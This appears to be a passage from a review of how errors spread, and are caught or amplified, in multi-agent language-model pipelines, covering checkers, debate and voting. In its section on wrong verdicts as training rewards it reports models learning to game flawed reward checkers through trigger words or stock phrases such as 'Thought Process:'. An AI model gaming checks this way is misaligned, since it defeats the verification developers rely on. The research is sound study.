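In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors decreased as answers passed between models. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning its claims had less factual support. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

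They also matched individual claims from one answer to the next and recorded what happened to them.

| Fate of the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| Correct claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

Amplification was much less common than correction, and transformation was rare. The difference from the snowball experiment probably comes from what the models could see and do. Each model in these chains had the original question and all earlier answers, and it rewrote the answer without turning it into a different kind of document. Models also have general knowledge of the topics used. A writer may well know how photosynthesis works, but one that receives only an analyst's text can't be expected to know Boeing's true costs. The paper describes tests with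 injected errors but doesn't report their results separately, so the two studies can't be compared directly on injected errors.

The lower score also exaggerates how much the chain corrected. The reported averages imply that, in the main experiment, GPT-5.3, the highest-scoring of the three models, always came first and Llama 3 70B, the lowest-scoring, always came third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 in first place, so working on earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by about 0.09. The rest of the 0.15 fall may come from the change of model.

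Factual accuracy meanwhile fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A model can reduce unsupported claims by deleting them, but it may also delete correct details. In a financial report, an omitted liability could be as serious as a false one.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

Errors grow in some systems and shrink in others, so it would be useful to predict which will happen before running a whole pipeline. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

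REPA compares two runs on the same question, one with an inserted error and one without. A scoring model rates how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs, from 0 to 1. Two relationships are then estimated for each agent:

change in input = A × changes in the material it receives

change in output = M × change in input

A describes how strongly changes in source material and other agents' messages affect what the agent reads, and M describes how strongly the agent responds. The agent dampens the change if M is below 1 and magnifies it if M is above 1.

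Suppose, using invented numbers, that an altered extract from the accounts changes the analyst's input by 0.5. The analyst has an M of 0.8, so its output changes by 0.4. The writer's input takes up 0.9 of that change, and the writer has an M of 0.5:

change in the final report = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18

Now suppose that the writer also reads the altered extract, which adds another 0.15 to the change in its input:

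change in the final report = (0.36 + 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.255

Halving the writer's M would reduce this to 0.128, while halving the analyst's would reduce it only to 0.165 because part of the error bypasses the analyst. So the best place to intervene depends on how the agents are connected as well as on how each one responds.

The full model scores false facts, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance separately, so A and M become tables of numbers. This lets one kind of error lead to another. If the analyst's hallucination score changes by 0.3 for each one-point change in the false-fact score of its input, the same 0.5 change in that input score changes the analyst's false-fact score by 0.4 and its hallucination score by 0.15. Both changes pass to the writer.

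Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows, including chains, voting and debate. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output responded to an error. The correlation between REPA's predicted ranking and the measured one averaged 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. It averaged 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original one without modeling the agents in between. The methods differed much less in predicting the size of the change, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 for REPA and 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

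REPA's advantage in ranking may come partly from distinguishing errors that every agent receives from those that reach a single agent, since the direct regression pooled the two cases. An error in shared material lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error given to one agent. The scoring model also received information about which error had been inserted, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence, so its ratings weren't fully blind.

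The researchers built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, to test the method more widely. It has 1,500 questions across seven subjects and three multi-step reasoning sets. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the ten settings and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A good ranking didn't guarantee a good estimate of size. REPA ranked conditions well for both DNA and photosynthesis, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.82, but its average error in estimating size was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis.

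Researchers can also use REPA to help choose where to add evidence. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents only to the agent REPA identified as the weak point. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Giving the documents to every agent used about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens as giving them to one. It was 4 points less accurate on the largest of the three models, 2 points more accurate on the smallest, and more than 2 points more accurate on the other.

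The evidence test did not compare REPA's chosen agent with a randomly chosen one, so the documents themselves may account for most of the gain. A repair test better supports REPA's choice of agent. The researchers disabled one or two agents in each workflow and allowed each method to restore one. REPA's choices raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%, and did better than choosing at random or picking the agent whose output had changed most. But the disabled agents returned a placeholder in place of an answer, which is much easier to locate than a plausible false figure.

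## What happens when the checker is wrong and is believed

A checker can cause errors as well as miss them. If it objects to a correct report, the generator may replace a correct figure with a wrong one, or the system may discard the report. If it passes a wrong report, later stages may treat the pass as proof that the report is correct and stop checking it. If developers use its verdicts as training rewards, a mistaken verdict trains the model to repeat whatever earned it.

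### How false alarms add up

Suppose several checkers read each financial report and any one of them can send it back. Each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly objects to 5% of correct reports. If their errors are independent, a correct report gets past five checkers with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so 23% of correct reports are sent back. With ten checkers, 40% are. In general, m independent checkers, each with a false-alarm rate of r, send back a share 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ of correct reports.

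The extra checkers also catch more errors, up to a point. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives both effects from one model. A share c of wrong outputs falls in a blind spot common to all the checkers, and each checker catches any other wrong output with probability s. Then

share of wrong outputs caught = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵐ)

As m grows, this share levels off at 1 − c, while the share of correct outputs that draw an objection keeps rising toward 100%.

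Gutiérrez assumes that repairs never introduce new errors, so the only harm from a false alarm is the time spent reviewing it. The table shows an example, with invented numbers, in which repairs can introduce errors. There are 1,000 reports, 900 of them correct, with c = 5%, s = 70% and r = 5%. Every report that draws an objection is revised once, which fixes half of the wrong ones and introduces errors into a fifth of the correct ones.

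| Checkers | Wrong reports caught (of 100) | Correct reports objected to (of 900) | Objections that are justified | Correct reports after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |
| 1 | 67 | 45 | 60% | 924 |
| 2 | 86 | 88 | 50% | 926 |
| 3 | 92 | 128 | 42% | 921 |
| 5 | 95 | 204 | 32% | 907 |
| 10 | 95 | 361 | 21% | 875 |

The third checker catches another six wrong reports, and revision fixes three of them. It also flags another 41 correct reports as wrong, and revision introduces errors into eight of those. With ten checkers, the company ends up with fewer correct reports than if it had checked nothing.

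The harm depends on how good the generator is. If only 500 of the 1,000 reports were correct to begin with, ten checkers would raise the number to about 697. As generators improve, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct work to wrongly object to, so the same checkers can begin to introduce more errors than they fix.

In practice, false alarms probably add up more slowly than this, because checkers tend to object to the same correct outputs, as they did in Huang and colleagues' test with 12 readings of each proof. The company could also require two of three checkers to agree before it sends a report back. If the checkers' errors were independent, this would cut the share of correct reports sent back from 14.3% to 0.7%, but it would also lower the share of errors outside the blind spot that are caught from 97.3% to 78.4%.

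### Reviewing the same work twice

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) measured this trade-off by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 Korean-language artifacts, ten each of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each artifact contained five planted errors (150 in total).

In the basic condition, the model reviewed each artifact once, in a fresh session. In the main two-round condition, the reviewer also wrote follow-up questions, and another session of the same model answered them in the role of the author. A new session then reviewed the artifact again with access to the questions and answers. A third condition added a second review by a session that had no information about the first review. The table gives averages per artifact, with the findings from both rounds combined.

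| | One review | Second review with questions and answers | Fresh second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 2.64 | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| False findings | 5.23 | 8.47 | 9.70 |
| Repeats of an error already found | 1.43 | 3.70 | 5.60 |

The second round with questions and answers found 0.39 more planted errors per artifact, but it also produced 3.24 more false findings. That is about eight false findings for each new error, compared with two in a single review. The second round found no new errors on half the artifacts.

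According to Song, the first review finds the easy errors, and a reviewer asked for more then produces doubtful findings. On one piece of code, the second round produced seven new findings, only one of which was a planted error. The other six included style suggestions, speculative worries about performance and hypothetical edge cases. Some reviewers also began criticizing the author's answers instead of the artifact. In a pilot, telling them not to do this reduced false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

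Pressure to find something new can't be the whole explanation, though. The fresh second reviewer didn't know that anyone had reviewed the artifact before, yet added the most false findings, 4.47 per artifact. Simply combining two reviews would also raise the total. Two separate reviews with 5.23 false findings each would give 10.46 if none overlapped, and the combined total was 9.70. Song ran the fresh-reviewer condition once per artifact and the others three times, so the difference between the two kinds of second review is less certain than the increase itself.

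Song concludes that one review is best, based on F1, a score that gives equal weight to finding errors and to avoiding false or repeated findings. F1 fell from 0.376 with one review to 0.303 with the second round. But the second round is worth running if an author can dismiss a false finding in a minute and a missed error wastes a day. Some of the "false" findings may have been real flaws that nobody had planted, although Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found them all false.

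Combining three separate reviews and keeping only findings that at least two of them reported gave an F1 of 0.393, the best result in the study. This was only slightly better than a single review and cost three times as much.

### Right answers turned wrong

Song's experiment ended with a list of findings, and nobody revised anything. To learn whether a check improves the final answers, we have to count how many change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. People have worried for a few years that checking would mostly make answers worse. According to Song, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) found that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

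*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of change in a system that checks factual claims. A judge reads a claim with up to eight passages of evidence and decides whether they support the claim, refute it, conflict with each other or don't give enough information. The system then tests the verdict against a set of rules. For example, it accepts "supported" only if the judge itself has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. It replaces any verdict that breaks a rule with "not enough information".

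Ten judges from eight model families each assessed the same 293 claims with the same evidence. Validation changed 114 verdicts.

| Effect of the change | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 57 |
| Wrong to right | 22 |
| Wrong before and after | 35 |

Seven judges ended up with fewer correct verdicts, one with the same number and two with more. Overall, validation reduced the number of correct verdicts by 35 out of 2,930, or 1.2 percentage points. One judge accounted for 15 of the 35. It often marked the evidence as covering only part of a claim it had labeled supported, and a rule rejected those verdicts.

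The design of the repair explains part of the loss. Validation can only change a verdict to "not enough information", so it helps only when that is the right answer. This was true of about a third of the claims based on Wikipedia, but only seven of the 100 real-world claims. On the real-world claims, even if validation changed only wrong verdicts, it would usually replace one wrong answer with another.

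A justified objection can still end in a wrong answer, as happened with the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the validation step changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Across the ten judges, 27 verdicts contradicted every passage the judge had marked with confidence. In 19 of these cases, following the judge's markings would have given the right answer.

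Other objections were mistaken. In a separate test with one small model as the judge, a rule sent claims containing words such as "said" or "declared" to a second model call, which checked whether the evidence showed who had said what. The second call overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. One of the claims it reviewed was that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because the rule matched "states" as a verb. On the 100 real-world claims, validation as a whole lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. A rule about conflicting evidence did much better, changing five wrong verdicts and correcting three of them.

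Answers can also flip without any critique. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same judge twice on identical requests, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. Two search methods that were more elaborate seemed to correct 6 verdicts and make 16 wrong, but in 21 of these 22 cases the judge had received the same request as before. Counts of helpful and harmful changes therefore need to be compared with the changes in a plain second run. The validation figures don't have this problem, because they come from comparing verdicts before and after validation within a single run.

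### Nineteen false alarms that did no visible harm

A checker can have a high false-alarm rate without spoiling correct work. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves programming-contest problems. It writes a program, runs it on the contest's public tests and then generates more tests of its own. To find the expected answer for each new test, it runs 16 simple, slow programs and accepts an answer that at least nine of them agree on. If the agreed answer is wrong, a correct program will fail the test.

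Wang and colleagues ran the generated tests on 117 programs that had already passed the public ones. The contest's hidden tests showed that 66 were correct and 51 were wrong. The generated tests rejected 40 of the wrong programs but also 19 of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 29%.

The researchers then ran the full system from each of these 19 points, once with the generated tests and once without.

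| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with and without the generated tests | 14 |
| Failed with and without them | 5 |
| Succeeded without them but failed with them | 0 |

The false alarms added an average of 5.64 recovery steps to the 14 successful runs, but they did not turn any success into a failure.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a second way of checking, in which the system can write and run short programs to test a specific idea, such as whether a formula holds on small inputs. In one case, a correct formula failed several generated tests. The system compared it with a brute-force solution on small cases, tried duplicates and edge cases, and searched for a counterexample. It found none, kept the formula and submitted it successfully.

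In this system, an alarm starts an investigation, and the correct program is kept in the meantime. In the fact-checking system, an objection immediately overwrites the verdict, and no later step can restore it. A failed test is also much easier to check than a reviewer's vague worry about performance, because it includes an input and an expected output that the system can recompute. The system also needs time for more than one attempt, since with only one it may permanently discard a correct program.

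This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The system could run its short test programs in both conditions, so we don't know how many of the 14 runs would have failed without them. The sample is also small. Only 14 runs could have gone from success to failure, and even if false alarms ruined 19% of such runs, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no failures. The five runs that failed in both conditions are also puzzling, since each began with a correct program.

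Overall, the generated tests helped slightly more than they hurt. Adding them raised the share of problems solved from 44.3% to 46.1%, about three more problems out of 167.

### A pass taken as proof

Of the 58 programs that passed the generated tests, 11 were still wrong. In the terms used for gates, the tests had α = 0.22 and β = 0.71, so a pass multiplied the odds that a program was correct by 3.3. The share of wrong programs fell from 44% before testing to 19% among those that passed, which is a useful improvement. But any later stage that treats a pass as proof of correctness will be wrong almost one time in five.

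False passes are also harder to undo than false alarms. After a false alarm, CP-Agent keeps working and may discover that the program was correct. After a pass, it submits the program and stops, without the further investigation that rescued correct programs after false alarms.

A long list of passed tests can make the evidence that a program is correct look stronger than it is. One randomly chosen generated test exposed 37.6% of the wrong programs, and 15 tests exposed 74.5%. If tests caught errors independently at the single-test rate, 15 would expose 99.9%. The actual figure is lower because wrong programs that pass the first few tests tend to pass the others.

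A false pass can affect later tasks too. CP-Agent stores some of its failed programs, together with later versions that passed its tests, as lessons for future problems. If the later version passed but was still wrong, the lesson would be bad. Overall, the lessons still raised the share of problems solved from 46.1% to 48.5%.

Models may also accept a false pass almost every time. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment with repeated web claims, the answering models almost never overruled a label that wrongly marked the sources as independent.

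### Wrong verdicts as training rewards

When developers use a checker in training, its mistakes can change the generator itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to a question and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it.

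A correct answer earns an average reward of β, the true-accept rate, and a wrong answer earns α, the false-accept rate. What the model can learn from is the difference between them:

β − α = 1 − α − (1 − β)

Suppose a model is trained with a reward of 1 for each answer a checker accepts and 0 for each it rejects, and each answer is scored against the average reward of its group. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate α and correct answers at rate β, the average gap between correct and wrong answers is β − α, which is 1 minus the checker's two error rates. When half the answers in a group are correct, a perfect checker gives an average reward of 0.5, so correct answers score 0.5 above it and wrong answers 0.5 below. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.8, the average reward is 0.55, and correct and wrong answers score on average only 0.25 above and below it. The training signal is half as strong but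 still favors correct answers. It disappears when α equals β, and if α is larger, training favors wrong answers. Common training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the scores by another factor.

Two checkers with the same ratio β/α are equally good for precision but can differ as sources of rewards. With β = 1 and α = 0.3 the signal is 0.7, but with β = 0.5 and α = 0.15 it is only 0.35.

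Experiments with random errors broadly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. With half of the rewards reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning. MATH-500 may make noisy rewards look better than they are. Purely random rewards raised a related model's score on it by 21.4 points, possibly because the model had seen the problems before.

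Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word, α is 0.01 and the signal is a nearly perfect 0.99. But on a question the model usually gets wrong, using the word is the surest way to earn a reward. Training makes the word more common, so α rises toward 1 and the signal shrinks toward zero. Random errors don't favor any such feature that the model could learn to repeat.

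Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in arithmetic tasks. With a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of damage, because it brought too little reward for the model to adopt it.

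Models can also learn to exploit flaws in a judge that nobody planted. One model judge tended to accept answers that opened as if about to reason through the problem. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Not every systematic error leads to collapse. Training can reinforce outputs that trigger the error only after the model happens to produce one, and some errors offer nothing to exploit. In one set of programming tasks, weak tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, the model may learn a harmless workaround. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

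A checker's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a source of rewards. Its errors can also become more frequent as the generator improves. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the same checker accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong one's. Even if it accepted every correct answer, the signal, meaning the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. But those experiments did not train the generator, and Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline during training as a hypothesis. The evidence on training is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

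Retraining the judge on known triggers prevented all eight collapses caused by false passes in one set of experiments, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth training step turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

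## Checkers that see each other's verdicts

In many systems, a checker reads other checkers' verdicts before giving its own. Models in a debate read one another's answers, and an AI code reviewer may see that another reviewer has already approved a change. Sharing verdicts can spread a correct finding. If one checker notices that the $2 million in the financial report is a customer deposit, the others can confirm it in the accounts. Sharing can also spread a mistake, so that several matching verdicts all come from one checker's misreading.

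Changing a verdict after seeing another checker's is often reasonable. If the other checker points to a contract that makes the deposit refundable, that is new evidence. Even a bare verdict deserves some weight if it comes from a checker with a good record. Conformity means changing a verdict because others disagree, by more than their evidence or reliability justifies. Herding is a group pattern in which later verdicts follow earlier ones, for whatever reason. In an information cascade, the earlier verdicts outweigh anything a checker could find by itself, so it follows them whatever it finds, and its verdict gives later checkers no new information.

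### How a line of checkers settles on the wrong verdict

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the classic model of this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose half of the company's reports are wrong, and several checkers judge one of them in turn. Each checker's own reading is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each checker also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them, and gives the verdict that is more likely to be right given those verdicts and its own reading. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it flips a coin.

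The first checker follows its own reading. The second gives the same verdict if its reading agrees, and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose both accept the report, but the third checker's reading suggests that the report is unsound. That reading cancels the first acceptance. The second acceptance is still some evidence that the report is sound, though it may have come from a coin flip. The third checker therefore accepts the report against its own reading, and every later checker is in the same position.

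If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third checker starts afresh. The probabilities for each pair are:

both right = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

both wrong = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

one of each = 0.21

A cascade starts within the first two checkers 79% of the time and within the first six 99% of the time. It settles on the wrong verdict 24.7% of the time, or 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595).

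When checkers work in a line and see earlier verdicts, the final verdict is right only 75.3% of the time, however long the line. Three checkers voting separately are right 78.4% of the time, 25 are right 98% of the time, and 101 are wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. Agreement is also much weaker evidence in a cascade. A hundred acceptances in a row raise the odds that the report is sound from even to about 3 to 1, while five independent acceptances would raise them to 69 to 1.

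Each checker in this model reasons soundly. The third is right 74.2% of the time if it takes the earlier verdicts into account, compared with 70% if it ignores them. But later checkers learn nothing from a verdict that only repeats earlier ones.

The one-quarter figure assumes that checkers flip a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they followed their own readings instead, the line would settle on the wrong verdict 15.5% of the time. The problem would disappear if each checker passed on both its verdict and what it had found in the report, because later checkers could then weigh all the evidence.

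### Herding among thousands of agents

Real models may give earlier choices more or less weight than the ideal checkers in the cascade model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running the same experiment on 13 models. The experiment is adapted from Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, and some people first saw how often others had downloaded each song.

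The researchers gave each AI agent a persona and a list of 48 new songs. The agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents worked without seeing other agents' choices. Eight groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations, and another eight groups saw the counts with the most popular songs listed first.

All 13 models herded, as measured by how far each group's recommendations diverged from those of agents who saw no counts. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people did when groups saw only the counts, and about four times as much when the list also put popular songs first. For every model given the sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the agents who saw no counts did.

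Stronger models herded less. With the sorted list, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. But models that herded less didn't necessarily recover from a bad start. Later choices moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 human groups, while the average change among the models with the sorted list was close to zero.

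The comparison with humans is loose because people listened to songs and the models read lyrics. Song recommendation also has no right answer. A checker that can compare a total with the ledger has much stronger evidence of its own than an agent choosing among unfamiliar titles, so it may be harder to sway.

### Why debate might add nothing to a vote

In a typical debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. A majority vote usually settles the result, so any gain over a single model could come from either the discussion or the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that it comes from the vote. Their argument has three main premises:

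- A model gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total. A model with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the others is right 60% of the time.
- Reading an answer adds one to its weight, however good or bad the argument for it.
- A model's chance of being right equals the average chance among the models whose answers it reads. This holds at the start for identical copies, and it continues to hold if they all read one another's answers.

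Suppose five copies start with weights of 6 and 4, and each reads all five first answers, including its own. On average, three of the answers are right, so the new chance of being right is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the chance rises to 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 40%. Averaged over every possible outcome, it stays at 60%. In general, for a model with total weight S and chance p of being right, reading n answers gives

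expected new chance = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate may move toward or away from the right answer, but the average across debates doesn't change.

Voting can turn a small advantage for the right answer into a large one, as in Condorcet's theorem. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most likely for voting to help, even if each model gives it less than half the time. The martingale proof covers each model's accuracy, but not the accuracy of a vote taken after the debate. That vote may improve accuracy less than one taken before the debate, because the models' answers are no longer independent.

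Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy, with the best of nine debate arrangements in the middle column.

| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher even though it used only the first round of answers. But Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and this debate 76%. On the other six sets, the same debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%.

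The arithmetic results also don't fit the theory well. A single answer was right 81% of the time, but a five-round debate was right only 67% of the time. If the five models had still averaged 81% accuracy, their majority could hardly have been wrong on a third of the questions. Debate seems to have made the models less accurate here instead of leaving their accuracy unchanged.

The researchers then used the answer key to stop models from abandoning a right answer during debate, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%. A real system has no answer key, so they also tried steering models toward the majority's answer. Accuracy was then 74% to 76%, better than in ordinary debate but slightly below the simple vote.

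### When one good argument can win

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from different premises and proves that debate can outperform a vote. In its model, each judge answers according to its interpretation of the task and uses the other judges' responses as evidence about which interpretation is right.

Suppose three judges must decide whether the $2 million is revenue or a deposit. Two call it revenue and give little reason. The third calls it a deposit and quotes the contract. Using invented numbers, say that each of the first two responses is twice as likely if the money is revenue, and the third is ten times as likely if it is a deposit. A judge that began with even odds would then put the odds of a deposit at

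1/2 × 1/2 × 10 = 2.5 to 1

The minority view wins because its argument contains more evidence. Under the counting rule in *Debate or Vote*, the same three responses would add two to the weight for revenue and one to the weight for a deposit.

The proof assumes that the right interpretation fits the task better than any other and leads to right answers more often. It also assumes that no judge rules this interpretation out, and that judges' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Finally, at least one first-round response must be more likely under the right interpretation than under any other, so that the right answer can spread from it.

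The two theories differ on whether a right answer is more persuasive than a wrong one because it comes with better evidence. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the theories are compatible because debate is neutral when the models' beliefs are symmetric and helps when a correct seed breaks the symmetry. But a group in the first theory can also contain a right answer, which has no special effect there because right and wrong answers each add one to the count.

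The conditions for a useful debate often don't hold. When every model is wrong, the debate has no correct answer to build on, and all 67 of Chen's models were wrong on 5.2% of competition mathematics problems. Several weak responses can also outweigh one good one. If five judges called the money in the example revenue, the odds would be about 3 to 1 against its being a deposit. The assumption that judges are independent is doubtful after the first round, when they may be repeating what they have read. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate this assumption.

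Logic puzzles should suit debate because a proposed solution is fairly easy to check. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), teams of models had to work out which characters in a puzzle were lying. Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles they fully solved from 17% to 69%, and of eight-character puzzles from 3% to 36%. These figures compare the results after debate with the teams' first attempts, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

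The models also varied greatly in how often they corrected a shared mistake. When a model belonged to a majority that was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% in one team. Wu and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the majority. But these models had made the mistake themselves, so some may have been unable to find it.

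### Debate and voting on the same budget

A fair test gives debate and voting the same amount of computation, called a matched budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared them this way for 23 small open models. In the debate, three copies of a model each gave an answer in each of three rounds, for nine answers in total. The vote took the majority among nine independent answers from the same model.

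| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Voting was clearly better than debate on common sense, and the other differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models had to read one another's answers. With that many tokens, voting could have included more than nine answers.

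Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But a vote among nine answers from the same three models beat their debate by an average of 1.04 percentage points across 80 teams. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about the same through the fifth round.

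Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that may affect other studies. Long debates exceeded the models' input limit without triggering a warning. With this corrected, debate matched voting instead of trailing it by 1.8 points. The team chose small models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on these tests for any method to show a gain. Debate may therefore work differently with stronger models on harder problems.

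Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, report that debate was more accurate than majority voting with the same number of model calls. GPT-4o inferred product features, such as neckline or heel height, from pictures and titles. A single answer was right 85.68% of the time, and the majority of ten answers was right 86.69% of the time. Two copies debating for five rounds, which also produced ten answers, were right 87.91% of the time.

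The true advantage was probably much smaller. The study also reports results for debates of two, three, four and five rounds, and in each of its five product categories, the score behind the 87.91% figure equals the best of these results. The figure therefore seems to combine the best length for each category, chosen after the results were known. The entry for five rounds gives an overall accuracy of 86.83%, although its category scores work out to 87.2%. Depending on which figure is used, five-round debate led voting by 0.1 to 0.5 points, or two to eight of the 1,610 products, and debate also had more text to read.

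The two-round debate did better, scoring 87.42% with only four answers. A short debate may therefore have been worthwhile on this task, where one copy can point out a detail in the picture that the other missed.

Yoa and colleagues compared a vote among seven answers with a debate among three agents. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.4% with voting and 74.8% with debate. On a set of the hardest competition problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.7% with voting and 86.4% with debate, but debate used 2.5 times as many tokens.

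Their own method has one model answer alone and consult another only when the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest doubt. This scored 87.2% on MATH-500 with about a fifth of the tokens that voting used. Over 2,000 test answers, the most confident were right 85.5% of the time and the least confident 50.9%. But the method would never send a confident mistake to a second model, and a misclassified deposit could easily be such a mistake.

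### Agreement after a debate

Even when debate doesn't reduce accuracy, it can make agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is right. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions from a set of 2,400. In the comparison condition, called reflection, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. This separates the effect of seeing other copies' answers from the effect of extra thinking.

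| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The gain in accuracy was small, and for Llama it could have been due to chance. Debate also used four times as many answers as the vote on the first three answers. After debate, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often than after separate reflection.

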